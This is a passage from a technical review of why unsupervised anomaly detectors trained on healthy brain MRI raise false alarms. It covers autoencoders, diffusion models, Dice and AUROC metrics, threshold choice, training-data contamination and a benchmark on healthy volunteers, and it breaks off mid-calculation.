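# False alarms from unsupervised anomaly detectors on tumour-free brain MRI

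## How a detector trained on healthy brains raises an alarm

Unsupervised anomaly detection looks for disease in medical images using a model trained only on healthy anatomy. The model marks whatever differs from that anatomy, and a radiologist can then examine the marked areas. In brain imaging, researchers have tried this method mostly on tumours, using magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Such detectors also mark healthy tissue, so an alarm alone is weak evidence of a tumour. The strength of that evidence depends on what counts as an alarm and who is scanned.

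An MRI scanner holds the head in a strong magnetic field, sends in radio pulses and records the signal that comes back, mostly from hydrogen in water and fat. It produces a stack of flat images called slices, each a grid of brightness values. Each value is a pixel in the slice. Because the slice has thickness, the value also represents a small block of tissue, called a voxel. This field tests detectors mostly on tumour scans from BraTS, the Brain Tumor Segmentation challenge. BraTS slices have 240 × 240 pixels, spaced 1 mm apart. In *MIRTO*, Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026) cropped their copy to remove empty slices, which left a median of 139 slices per patient. Each BraTS voxel is one cubic millimetre, so a brain of about 1,400 cm³ contains about 1.4 million voxels.

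The operator chooses the timing of the pulses, so scans of the same head can look quite different. On T1-weighted images fluid is dark and white matter is lighter than grey matter. On T2-weighted images water is bright, so both the swelling around a tumour and the fluid that normally fills the brain's cavities show up clearly. FLAIR (fluid-attenuated inversion recovery) resembles T2 but suppresses the signal from free fluid, so swollen tissue stands out against dark fluid. Radiologists may also inject a contrast agent before a T1 scan to show where a tumour has made blood vessels leaky.

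Tumour-finding software is usually built by training a neural network on many scans in which experts have outlined every tumour by hand. Behrendt, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) describe the drawbacks of this approach in *A review of deep learning-based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in brain MRI*. Outlines are slow and expensive to make, and experts disagree, so ideally several of them outline the same scan. Even a network trained on perfect outlines can find only the kinds of lesion that were in its training set. A model of normal anatomy needs no outlines, and in principle it can flag a disease that nobody thought to include. But nothing in its training separates a tumour from any other departure from the norm, and healthy brains also depart from the norm in many ways.

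### From scan to flagged region

Most groups first strip the skull from the image, align the head with a standard template and resize the result. They then train a model on scans of people presumed healthy. The model is typically an autoencoder, which squeezes an image into a much smaller code and rebuilds it, or a diffusion model, which adds noise to an image and removes it again. Many of these models work on one slice at a time. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (Mahé, Bannier and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies, of which 23 processed slices and ten processed whole volumes.

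Given a new image x, the trained model produces a reconstruction x̂, a healthy-looking version of the same image. The hope is that healthy tissue comes back nearly unchanged and that a tumour, which has no counterpart in the training scans, does not. Subtracting one image from the other then shows where the tumour is. Miwa, Shiraishi and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Test for Anomaly Detections by Variational Auto-Encoders*, who built a significance test on top of such a detector, write the score of pixel i as

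E_i = |x_i − x̂_i|

and flag pixel i if E_i is at least λ, a threshold that the user picks. If a pixel has brightness 0.80 in the image and 0.35 in the reconstruction, its score is 0.45, and it lights up at λ = 0.4 but not at λ = 0.5. All the scores together form the anomaly map, and all the pixels at or above λ form the flagged region. (The bars around the difference discard its sign, so a spot that the model rendered too dark counts the same as one that it rendered too bright.)

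That formula has no term for tumours. A large E_i means that the model reproduced a pixel badly, which can also happen in healthy tissue, for instance where the model blurs a sharp edge.

Raw anomaly maps are speckled, so most pipelines smooth them before applying the threshold. Miwa and colleagues average each score with its neighbours. Others use a median filter, often over a block of 5 × 5 × 5 voxels, which replaces each score with the middle value of the 125 in the block. A lone voxel with a score of 0.9 among neighbours at 0.1 drops to 0.1, as intended. But the filter also erases any real lesion of 62 voxels or fewer on a low-scoring background, because the lesion can never fill more than half of a block. Some pipelines also delete small flagged clusters afterwards. Both steps reduce false alarms but also remove small lesions, and the size of the filter determines which lesions it removes.

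One option is to set the threshold from healthy scans alone, say at the 98th percentile of their errors. It then flags 2% of healthy voxels, or about 28 cm³ in an average brain, provided that new scans resemble the ones used to set it. The more common option is to pick the threshold that best matches the tumour outlines in a set of annotated scans. Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, point out that classical anomaly detection instead starts from an acceptable number of false positives and sets the threshold to match.

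Some detectors compare features that a neural network extracts from a scan with those of healthy scans, instead of reconstructing the image itself. They also score each location and apply a threshold, so what follows holds for them too.

### One per cent of what?

A false-positive rate is the share of truly negative things that the detector flags. The things can be voxels, slices or whole scans:

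- per voxel, it is the number of flagged healthy voxels divided by all healthy voxels;
- per slice, it is the share of tumour-free slices in which the detector flags something;
- per scan, it is the share of people without a tumour in whose scan the detector flags something.

People quote false-alarm rates per voxel, per slice and per person as percentages, and these can differ enormously for the same detector. Even a voxel rate of 1% amounts to 14 cm³ in a brain of 1,400 cm³, the volume of a ball 3 cm across. A radiologist would have to take a mark of that size seriously. Among 100 healthy people with 139 slices each, the slice and person rates can change with the arrangement of the flagged tissue, even if the voxel rate stays at exactly 1%.

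| What the detector flags | Voxel rate | Slice rate | Scan rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cm³ in everyone, as specks spread over all slices | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 14 cm³ in everyone, as one ball 3 cm across | 1% | about 22% | 100% |
| 140 cm³ in ten people, as one ball 6.4 cm across, and nothing in the other ninety | 1% | about 5% | 10% |

The share of clean slices a detector flags does not determine the share of healthy people it flags. If it flagged 1% of clean slices in scans of 139 slices each, anywhere from 1% to 100% of healthy people could have at least one flagged slice. If the errors were independent, the share would be 1 − 0.99^139, or about 75%. In practice, errors probably cluster because neighbouring slices look alike, which would make the share lower.

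The scan rate also depends on how much flagged tissue counts as an alarm. If a single voxel is enough, the rate can reach 100% simply because of how the anomaly maps are scaled. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee, for example, rescale each map so that its lowest score in the brain becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This is harmless in their study, where every test subject has a tumour. In a healthy person, though, the worst-reconstructed voxel would also score 1, however good the reconstruction was, so any plain threshold below 1 would flag something in every scan.

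For a single patient, the more useful measure is the false-positive volume, the amount of non-tumour tissue that the detector flags in one scan. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee compute it by multiplying the number of flagged voxels outside the marked tumour by the volume of a voxel. The result is in cubic centimetres, so it can be compared with the size of real tumours. Their BraTS test patients had a median tumour volume of 91.7 cm³, and the smallest tumour was 7.3 cm³. A false alarm of 14 cm³ is therefore small next to the median tumour but nearly twice the size of the smallest.

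### Dice and AUROC

Studies in this field usually report two numbers other than these rates as their main results, and neither gives the alarm rate in healthy people.

The Dice score measures how well the flagged region P overlaps the marked tumour C:

Dice = 2|P ∩ C| / (|P| + |C|)

The Dice score runs from 0, when the flagged region and the tumour don't overlap, to 1, when they are identical. Mahé and colleagues found that unsupervised detectors generally score between about 0.30 and 0.75, while networks trained on outlined tumours now routinely pass 0.90 on BraTS. Suppose a detector flags a whole tumour plus 14 cm³ of healthy tissue. Its Dice score is 0.93 if the tumour measures 91.7 cm³, but 0.51 if it measures 7.3 cm³. In a healthy person there is no tumour to overlap, so Dice is 0 whether the detector flags one voxel or half the brain. If it correctly flags nothing, the formula gives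 0/0. Studies that report Dice therefore compute it on patients.

Researchers usually choose the threshold by its Dice score. Behrendt and colleagues cite an experiment by Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues in which a threshold tuned on diseased scans gave a Dice score of 0.693, against 0.587 for one set at the 98th percentile of healthy scans. But Dice does not measure how the tuned threshold performs on people without a tumour. Many groups even tune on the test patients themselves. In the review by Mahé and colleagues, ten studies did so and ten used a separate validation set. Scores from tuning on the test patients are upper bounds that no clinic could count on.

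AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots the share of tumour voxels flagged against the share of healthy voxels flagged as the threshold is lowered. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen tumour voxel scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

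AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, so it does not give the number of alarms. Adding a positive constant to every score leaves AUROC unchanged but can flag far more tissue at a fixed threshold λ. A detector with a high AUROC can also flag a lot of healthy tissue. For example, suppose a 1,400 cm³ brain contains a 92 cm³ tumour, and 5% of the healthy voxels outscore the entire tumour while the other 95% score below it. The AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold low enough to catch a single tumour voxel also flags at least 65 cm³ of healthy brain.

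Some studies compute AUROC over voxels, others over slices or whole subjects, and Mahé and colleagues warn against comparing the values. Among the autoencoder studies in their review, the best slice-level AUROC was 0.992 and the best voxel-level one 0.886, a gap they attribute to the different tasks. According to Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee, an anomaly map can also score well at slice level merely by tracking how much brain each slice contains. An AUROC over whole scans from both patients and healthy people would at least include healthy people, but it would still average over every threshold, including ones that no hospital would choose.

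### What counts as tumour-free

All of these rates need a supply of images without tumours, and researchers use the phrase for images that differ in ways that matter.

The clearest case is a scan of a healthy volunteer. The IXI collection holds about 600 of them, from three London hospitals, with T1 and T2 images but no FLAIR. The young-adult part of the Human Connectome Project holds about 1,200 people between 22 and 35. Both are used mostly as training data. Because the brain's fluid-filled cavities commonly enlarge with age, a detector trained only on the second group may well flag the ordinary brain of a seventy-year-old. The label "healthy" is also imprecise, as Mahé and colleagues found that studies were inconsistent in reporting how they had screened their healthy subjects.

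A tumour-free slice from a tumour patient may still show abnormal tissue. Miwa and colleagues tested on 939 slices with a tumour and 941 without, from a dataset of patients with lower-grade glioma, a tumour of the brain's supporting cells, that Buda, Saha and Mazurowski published in 2019. The 941 slices have no marked tumour, but they come from people who have one a few centimetres away. Because a glioma grows inside a closed skull, it pushes on its surroundings, and the tissue in neighbouring slices may be swollen or out of place. Annotators outline the tumour but leave the displaced tissue unmarked. As Behrendt and colleagues note, a detector that works properly should flag this displacement, which is then counted as a false positive. The false-positive rate on these slices therefore includes both real mistakes and correct detections of the tumour's side effects, so it cannot be assumed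 to apply to healthy people.

Eight of the 33 studies in the review by Mahé and colleagues took their healthy training slices from BraTS, where every subject has a glioma. Frotscher and colleagues object that such slices can hardly count as coming from healthy brains. A model trained on them may learn to treat mild tissue displacement as normal. It would then raise fewer alarms on tumour-free slices from other patients, but would be no better at recognising a healthy person.

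Some tumour-free scans show other abnormalities, such as the scar of an old stroke, the plaques of multiple sclerosis, or the small bright spots in the white matter that often come with ageing blood vessels. Even specialists find some of these hard to classify. Bright spots may be considered normal in an old person, but similar-looking spots from small strokes matter clinically. An alarm on a stroke scar is a false positive if the detector is meant to find tumours, but a true positive if it is meant to find any brain disease.

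## Autoencoders and diffusion models: why healthy tissue gets flagged

Detectors flag stroke scars and displaced tissue, which differ from normal anatomy, but they also flag healthy tissue because their models cannot reproduce a healthy brain exactly. A model that reproduced every image exactly would be useless too, since it would reproduce the tumour and leave the anomaly map blank. The width of the code in an autoencoder and the amount of noise in a diffusion model control the trade-off between these two failures.

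### What a narrow code leaves out

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns an image x into a short list of numbers z, called the latent code, and the decoder turns z back into an image x̂. The variational autoencoder (VAE) adds randomness to this. As Marzoug and Akhloufi (2026) explain in *Variational Autoencoders for Medical Image Segmentation*, its encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the code, and the number itself is a random draw:

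z = μ + σε

where ε is noise from a standard bell curve. Training adjusts both networks to minimise this sum over the healthy scans:

reconstruction error + β × D_KL

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the standard normal distribution. For one number in the code, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1. If μ and σ have those values for every image, the number carries no information about the image. Minimising D_KL therefore tends to remove the detail that helps lower the reconstruction error, and the weight β sets the balance between the two terms.

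Detection relies on the autoencoder's code being too small to describe anything but the ordinary features of a brain. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in 3D Brain MRI using Deep Learning* (2022), Behrendt, Bengs and colleagues used a plain autoencoder that compresses a scan of 64 × 77 × 66 voxels into 512 numbers, one for every 635 voxels. A code of that size can record the shape of the head, the width of the fluid-filled cavities and the overall brightness, but not the exact course of every fold in the cortex, the brain's outer layer of grey matter. These folds differ from one person to the next.

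The decoder must output a value for every pixel, even when the code does not determine it. Suppose that among healthy people whose T2 scans have the same code, a pixel at the edge of a fold shows bright fluid (0.9) in half of them and cortex (0.5) in the other half. The decoder must give all of them the same value. The mean, 0.7, minimises the average squared error, but it is wrong by 0.2 for every person. Now suppose a tumour raises cortex from 0.5 to 0.7, and the model correctly restores the healthy value of 0.5. The error is also 0.2, so no threshold separates that tumour from an ordinary fold.

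Training on the absolute error doesn't remove the problem. The best single value is then the median, so if 70% of these people had fluid at the pixel, the decoder would output 0.9. That would be exactly right for that 70% and wrong by 0.4 for the other 30%. Fewer healthy people would have a high score there, but their scores would be twice as high.

A pixel deep in the white matter looks much the same in everyone, so the decoder reconstructs it almost correctly. The errors in healthy brains therefore collect along borders such as the folds, the walls of the fluid-filled cavities and the outer surface. These errors tend to form thin lines, which a median filter can largely remove. That probably explains why Kascenas and colleagues, cited in the 2026 review by Behrendt and colleagues, found that filtering raised the Dice score of a VAE by 39% but that of a much sharper model by only 2%.

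Widening the code to fix this can let the network learn to copy patches and edges in general, including those that don't belong in a healthy brain. Luo and colleagues (2023) varied the size of the code. According to Mahé and colleagues, small codes oversmoothed the image and weakened the contrast of lesions, and very large ones partly rebuilt the lesions. Lambert and colleagues (2021) compared dense codes, which are lists of numbers, with spatial codes, which keep the layout of the image as a coarse map. Models with spatial codes tended to rebuild the lesions and scored lower.

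Another approach leaves the reconstruction alone and judges each error against the error expected at that spot. Sato and colleagues (2019) trained a VAE to output an expected spread for every pixel along with its value, then divided the error by that spread. An error of 0.2 would score 1 at a fold with an expected spread of 0.2, but 10 in white matter with a spread of 0.02. This lowers the scores of healthy folds, but it lowers the score of a tumour on a fold just as much. The method beat the models it was compared with on T1 scans, though its AUROC over the pixels of T1 tumour scans was only 0.58, close to chance.

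### Baur's comparison and Chen's threshold

Baur, Denner and colleagues (2021) ran the main early comparison of these models in *Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images*, covering plain autoencoders, VAEs, adversarial autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains an image generator against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. They trained on their own FLAIR slices and tested on their own patients and on public collections of multiple sclerosis scans. They recommended the VAE because it had few settings to tune, trained stably and performed competitively. They also found that models whose codes had a spatial layout reproduced lesions in their reconstructions.

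The best lesion outlines in Baur and colleagues' comparison came from restoration, an unusual use of the VAE by Chen and colleagues (2020). It changes the patient's scan step by step to improve the VAE's training objective, rather than subtracting the decoder's output from the scan. This makes the image more typical of healthy brains, while a penalty discourages large departures from the original. Because the scan already contains the patient's own folds, the method doesn't need to rebuild them from a code, and in principle it changes only the lesion. *MADGAN* (Han, Rundo and colleagues, 2020) presents restoration as a response to the many false positives that reconstruction models produce. Restoration's strong result in Baur's comparison fits that account, but the ranking is based on how well the methods outlined lesions in patients, and a method that does this well can still raise alarms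 in healthy people.

Chen and colleagues also set the threshold from healthy scans alone, starting from the false-positive rate that they were willing to allow.

Every model flags the same share of the healthy voxels used to set its threshold, however blurry its reconstructions are. A blurrier model gets a higher threshold, so it misses fainter lesions. But the allowed share is an average over all voxels, and the flagged ones lie where the model's errors are largest. If the allowed share is 1%, or 14 cm³ in an average brain, almost all of that volume could be in the brain's folds.

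### How much noise to add

A diffusion model has no narrow code. It prevents copying by burying the image in noise. With x as the original image, the noisy version after t steps is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is random noise and ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t rises to the final step T, often 1,000. The network sees healthy scans at randomly chosen noise levels in training and learns to recover the clean image, or equivalently the noise. To generate a new brain from nothing, one would start from pure noise at step T. To look for a tumour, the operator adds noise to the patient's scan only up to an intermediate step T′, lets the network remove it and compares the result with the scan. Wyatt and colleagues (2022) brought this partial-noise method to brain MRI in a model called AnoDDPM.

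Choosing T′ involves the same trade-off as choosing the width of the code in an autoencoder. If T′ is small, the noisy image still clearly shows the tumour, and the network reproduces it. If T′ is large, the noise hides both the tumour and the healthy anatomy around it, so the network fills in a generic brain. The detector then flags the patient's real folds because they differ from the generic ones.

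Ideally some intermediate T′ would hide the tumour and leave the folds visible. With ordinary noise, which is independent from pixel to pixel, such a T′ may not exist for large tumours. The eye, or a network, can average the noise over a whole object, so large objects stay visible for longer as noise is added. The table compares a detail of ten pixels with a tumour of 1,000 pixels (about 3.6 cm across at 1 mm per pixel), each 0.3 brighter than its surroundings. It uses a common schedule, in which the variance of the noise added at each step rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. The last two columns show how far the average brightness of each object stands out, in standard deviations of the averaged noise.

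| T′ | Weight on the image | Weight on the noise | 10-pixel detail | 1,000-pixel tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 9.9 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| 750 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

At every noise level the tumour stands out ten times as clearly as the detail, so noise that hides the tumour also hides the detail. The real difference is smaller, because a trained network can use more than brightness (it can infer part of a fold from the rest of the fold). Still, the difference may explain why Wyatt and colleagues replaced ordinary noise with simplex noise, which varies smoothly and forms blobs. Blobs can hide a large object at a noise level that spares more of the fine detail, and they found that the change helped remove tumours from the reconstruction.

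Bercea and colleagues (2023) found that the best noise level depends on the size of the lesion, which is unknown before detection, and called this the noise paradox. Their method makes a first reconstruction, masks the regions that differ most from the scan, and has the model repaint only those. It beat AnoDDPM, particularly on small lesions, but on a collection of stroke scans its Dice score was still 0.37 for the largest quarter of lesions and 0.07 for the smallest, although Dice is harsher on small lesions. THOR, a related model by the same group, puts the patient's original tissue back during denoising wherever it looks healthy. Both methods keep more healthy tissue unchanged, but they depend on a first pass to tell which tissue is healthy.

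The way the network removes the noise also affects which healthy tissue gets flagged. It can estimate the clean image in one pass, or work back step by step, adding a little fresh randomness along the way. The single pass averages over the possibilities, much like the VAE's decoder. In the earlier example, where fluid (0.9) and cortex (0.5) are equally likely at the edge of a fold, it might output 0.7 and be wrong by 0.2 every time. The step-by-step method produces a sharp image with one of the two values, so it is right half the time and wrong by 0.4 the other half. The average error is the same, but at a threshold of 0.3 only the sharper image produces false alarms. Damudi and Kini (2024) found that the two methods outlined lesions about equally well, and that the single pass was far faster.

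### Conditioning on the input: cDDPM

The conditioned diffusion model (cDDPM) is designed to keep T′ large enough to remove tumours without losing the look of the patient's healthy tissue. *Guided Reconstruction with Conditioned Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Behrendt, Maack and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that noise destroys the local brightness of a scan, which varies a lot between scanners and patients. An ordinary denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM) then fills in the wrong brightness, and healthy tissue shows up in the anomaly map.

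Their model gets the brightness by another route. An extra encoder reads the noise-free slice and compresses it into 128 numbers. A slice has 96 × 96 pixels, so that is one number for every 72 pixels. The denoising network combines these numbers with the noise level and uses them to rescale its internal features f at every layer:

f′ = (1 + γ) · f + δ

where γ and δ come from the 128 numbers. The noisy image supplies the shapes and the code supplies the brightness. The 128 numbers are, in effect, a narrow autoencoder code, and they should leave out the tumour for the same reason that such a code leaves out the folds.

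Two demonstrations support this division of labour. When the researchers started from pure noise, the ordinary DDPM produced a generic brain that barely resembled the patient's, while the cDDPM produced a blurred image with roughly the patient's pattern of brightness. When they cropped the extra encoder's input slice, the cDDPM reproduced the right brightness only in the part of the brain that the crop still covered. But a large bright tumour is also a coarse pattern of brightness, so some of it could pass through the code too.

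They trained the model on healthy scans from IXI, with separate versions for T1 and T2, and tested it on four patient datasets covering gliomas (BraTS), strokes, multiple sclerosis, and the white-matter spots that come with ageing vessels. To avoid picking one noise level T′, they averaged the reconstructions from steps 250, 500 and 750. Compared with the ordinary DDPM using the same averaging, the model raised the Dice score from 0.503 to 0.563 on tumours, from 0.202 to 0.242 on strokes and from 0.097 to 0.140 on multiple sclerosis. On the white-matter spots, the score fell from 0.121 to 0.116. Only the gains on tumours and strokes were statistically significant. All these scores use the threshold that gave the best Dice on the test patients, so they are upper bounds.

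The evidence that conditioning reduces false positives is thinner. It consists mostly of example anomaly maps, higher Dice scores and a comparison of brightness histograms. Behrendt, Maack and colleagues report that conditioning cut the mismatch between the input and reconstruction histograms by factors of 2.3, 4.0 and 17.0, depending on how they altered the input's contrast. They call the measure a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the formula they print is the difference between the entropies of the two histograms. Entropy depends on the heights of the bars but not on their positions, so a reconstruction that was uniformly too bright would score zero, the same as a perfect match, even though conditioning is meant to correct that fault.

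They also reported how accurately the models reproduced 158 healthy IXI scans held out from training, but not how much of these scans a detector would flag.

Post-processing also hides some of the problem. Before scoring, they stripped three layers of voxels from the surface of the brain, because reconstructions are poor at the sharp edge there. With 2 mm voxels, this removes a rim about 6 mm deep, which is more than the thickness of the cortex. The detector therefore cannot flag anything in that rim, whether it is healthy tissue or tumour.

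### A better copy is not always a better detector

Behrendt, Maack and colleagues ran many models through the same pipeline, so their results show how reconstruction quality relates to detection. The models include a denoising autoencoder by Kascenas and colleagues, which learns to remove coarse noise from healthy scans. At test time, it receives the patient's scan with no noise added.

| Model | Average error on healthy T2 scans | Tumour error ÷ healthy error (BraTS) | Best Dice, tumours | Best Dice, multiple sclerosis |
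|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.032 | 3.5 | 0.331 | 0.081 |
| DDPM | 0.014 | 6.2 | 0.503 | 0.097 |
| cDDPM | 0.010 | 7.4 | 0.563 | 0.140 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.008 | 7.2 | 0.488 | 0.076 |

The denoising autoencoder reproduced healthy brains best, with a quarter of the VAE's error. On multiple sclerosis it did no better than the VAE, and on tumours it did worse than both diffusion models. Behrendt, Maack and colleagues attribute this to its training noise, which resembles tumours, so the network learned to remove tumour-like blobs but copies lesions that look different.

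Multiplying the second column by the third gives a rough estimate of each model's average error on tumours. It is rough because the healthy errors come from IXI and the ratios from BraTS. The estimates are about 0.114 for the VAE, 0.088 for the DDPM, 0.072 for the cDDPM and 0.058 for the denoising autoencoder. The better a model copied healthy tissue, the better it copied tumours too. The sharper models could still detect more because their healthy error fell faster than their tumour error.

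The threshold rule of Chen and colleagues can be used to estimate whether each model would detect a typical tumour voxel. Suppose that errors in healthy tissue follow an exponential distribution, with many small errors and progressively fewer large ones. A threshold that flags 1% of healthy voxels is then 4.6 times their average error. For the VAE, this threshold is 0.149, which is above its average tumour error, so it would miss the typical tumour voxel. For the cDDPM, it is 0.045, well below its average tumour error of 0.072. The real distribution probably has a heavier tail because errors cluster along the brain's folds, and this would raise both thresholds.

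Two 2026 reviews of the wider literature reach the same conclusion. Mahé and colleagues state that higher reconstruction fidelity doesn't guarantee better detection, and can make it worse when the model also reproduces the disease. They found that scores overlapped heavily across model families, and that the type of disease mattered more than the type of model. Behrendt and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which accurate models tend to miss lesions by copying them and heavily constrained models raise false alarms because their reconstructions are blurred. Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues (2025) have proposed a more direct measure, which scores a reconstruction on whether it preserves healthy regions and corrects only the abnormal ones.

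### Beaten by brightness

Meissen and colleagues (2021) tested whether detectors like these were better than no model at all. They evened out the brightness distribution of FLAIR scans with histogram equalisation and flagged everything above a threshold. The method needed no training, so it learned nothing about healthy anatomy, but it beat several learned detectors on tumours, multiple sclerosis and white-matter spots. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection using Aggregated Normative Diffusion* (2023) attributes the method's success to these lesions looking bright against the surrounding tissue on FLAIR. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a later benchmark of detectors on medical images, repeated the test on BraTS 2021 scans, and thresholding came second by Dice, ahead of more elaborate diffusion-based methods.

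A poor reconstruction can make the anomaly score behave like a brightness threshold. If a model were so blurry that it returned the same grey value c everywhere, a pixel of brightness x would score |x − c|, and any pixel much brighter or darker than average would be flagged. A blurry autoencoder is partway to that extreme. It can perform well on FLAIR because the lesions are bright, even if it has learned little about anatomy. In a further study, Meissen and colleagues (2022) artificially changed the structure of normal brains without changing the brightness, and the autoencoders they tested failed to detect the changes. They described the usual methods as detecting white objects more than anomalies.

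Behrendt, Maack and colleagues suspect that this explains the high scores of autoencoders in Baur's comparison, which used FLAIR. In their own tests on T2 and T1, the autoencoders did worse, and so did thresholding. Its best Dice was 0.303 on tumours in T2 scans, just behind the VAE's 0.331, and 0.047 on strokes in T1 scans, against the VAE's 0.156. On T2, normal fluid is as bright as swollen tissue, and on T1 old strokes are dark. So the brightness rule is a serious rival only where the disease happens to be the brightest thing in the image. (On T2 tumour scans, the learned detectors that Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee tested in 2026 all beat it on Dice when each method could flag the same volume.)

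On a tumour-free scan, a detector that responds mostly to brightness will flag the harmless bright spots of an ageing brain, even if it reconstructs the rest of the brain very well.

Meissen and colleagues also found that scoring only the central slices of each scan made results look substantially better than scoring all of them. Seven of the 33 studies that Mahé and colleagues reviewed used only selected slices, usually from the middle of the brain. Any count of false alarms in those studies excludes the slices they left out.

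### Tumours among the healthy scans

All these methods assume that the training scans are healthy, but a large training set drawn from routine hospital scans would contain some disease, because radiologists miss things. Behrendt, Bengs and colleagues measured the effect of this by adding tumour scans on purpose. They trained their autoencoder on 600 healthy T1 scans from IXI and OASIS-3, a collection from a study of ageing, then repeated the training with about 3%, 6% and 12% of BraTS scans mixed in. They tested it on 320 other healthy scans and 160 other tumour scans, scoring each scan by its average reconstruction error.

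| Tumour scans in the training set | AUROC over whole scans |
|---|---|
| none | 0.935 |
| about 3% | 0.889 |
| about 6% | 0.835 |
| about 12% | 0.804 |

With clean training data, a randomly chosen healthy scan scored higher than a randomly chosen tumour scan about 7% of the time. With 12% contamination, this happened about 20% of the time because the contaminated model rebuilt the tumours, as the example reconstructions show. To catch as many patients as before, an operator would have to lower the threshold and accept more alarms in healthy people.

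Part of the drop may come from differences between the scan collections. The added tumour scans and the test patients both came from BraTS, while all the healthy scans came from IXI and OASIS-3, which differ from BraTS in scanner and preparation as well as in disease. Some of the original AUROC may therefore reflect these differences, and the added scans may have taught the model what BraTS images look like in general, as well as what tumours look like. Adding tumour scans from a different source would separate the two effects. Either way, the result supports Frotscher and colleagues' objection to training on the tumour-free slices of patients.

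The study also tested cleaning the data during training. Every five passes through the training set, the procedure removed scans whose error was more than 1.3 to 1.5 times the average, depending on the setting. This helped noticeably at 6% and 12% contamination, but not much at 3%. At every setting, it removed more healthy scans than tumour scans, and the healthy ones tended to be unusual, including brains of older people. The model therefore trains on fewer old brains, which makes it more likely to flag healthy old brains.

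## The Tübingen benchmark: false positives in healthy volunteers

Most studies test their detectors on patients, so they cannot show how often the detectors raise false alarms on healthy brains, old or young. In December 2025, Frotscher and colleagues, led from the University Hospital Tübingen, published a comparison of eight detectors tested on subjects who included 1,061 healthy volunteers.

The Tübingen researchers trained each detector once on 2,976 T1 scans and once on 2,972 T2 scans, all from healthy people aged 6 to 89. The scans came from six scanners and four collections: IXI, the young-adult part of the Human Connectome Project (HCP), HCP's scans of 5- to 21-year-olds, and CamCAN, a Cambridge study of adults of all ages. To tune settings and thresholds, they set aside 92 patients, about a tenth of each patient collection. Judging by how much each collection shrank, 41 of the 92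 had a stroke, 37 a tumour, eight multiple sclerosis and six white-matter spots from ageing blood vessels. They tested the detectors on the remaining patients.

The healthy volunteers came from three collections that played no part in training:

- the Transdiagnostic Connectome Project (TCP), 92 people with T1 and T2 scans, which Frotscher and colleagues count as similar to the training scans;
- the 1000 Functional Connectomes Project (FCON), 244 people at six sites with T1 scans only, 139 of them from scanners with a 1.5-tesla magnet and 105 from 3-tesla scanners;
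- HCP Aging, 725 middle-aged and older adults with T1 and T2 scans, all from one scanner.

### Features instead of brightness

Four of the eight detectors rebuild the image and score the difference, like the autoencoders and diffusion models described earlier. All four use nearly the same network, so the differences between them come mostly from how they prevent copying. RIAD hides a patchwork of squares and predicts the hidden parts from the visible ones, repeating this until it has predicted every pixel. IterMask first rebuilds a slice from its fine detail alone, without the broad pattern of brightness, and then repeatedly shrinks a mask towards the areas that it still reproduces badly. ANDi is a diffusion model that measures its error at many noise levels and takes the geometric mean, which stays low unless the error is high at most of them. (Frotscher developed ANDi. The team invited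 the lead authors of the original papers to review its versions of their methods.)

Disyre is less purely unsupervised. Its developers add artificial lesions of random shape, texture and brightness to healthy scans, and the network learns to remove them. It never trains on a real tumour, but its training includes a guess about what lesions look like.

The other four detectors are feature-based. Each passes a brain slice through a network already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. For each location in the slice, the network's inner layers produce a list of numbers, called features, that describes the texture and edges around that point. The detector models these features rather than the brightness values.

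PatchCore is the simplest and involves no training at all. It stores the features of 92 healthy scans, thins the store to 1% of its size, and scores a location p in a new scan by the distance from its features f(p) to the nearest stored entry m:

score(p) = min over m of ‖f(p) − m‖

A location gets a low score if it resembles anything in the healthy store. The other three methods rebuild the features and score the mismatch. Reverse distillation (RD) trains a second network to reproduce the features from a compressed code. The structural feature autoencoder (FAE) compares the original and rebuilt features in small windows, by local pattern as well as magnitude. UniAD hides each location's neighbourhood from the layers that rebuild it, so that the network cannot copy its input.

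Feature maps are coarser than the image. UniAD's map has 14 × 14 cells for a slice of 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell covers a square 16 mm across, and a 5 mm plaque fills about a tenth of it. In *Unsupervised Pathology Detection*, an earlier comparison of 13 detectors, Lagogiannis, Meissen and colleagues (2023) suspected that this coarseness was why two feature-based methods did poorly on small strokes. The Tübingen results fit that explanation. On T1 scans of multiple sclerosis, at thresholds fixed in advance, no feature-based method had a Dice score above 0.05, while Disyre reached 0.139 and ANDi 0.125.

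### A threshold chosen on patients

For each detector, Frotscher and colleagues chose the threshold with the best mean Dice score on the 92 validation patients and kept it fixed. This avoided tuning on the test patients, but the validation set included no healthy people.

A short calculation shows how much healthy tissue such a threshold can let through. Suppose that a detector flags P voxels in a patient, of which T lie in a lesion of C voxels, so that its Dice score is D = 2T / (P + C). Lowering the threshold slightly adds n more voxels, and a share p of these lie in the lesion. The new score is

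2(T + pn) / (P + n + C)

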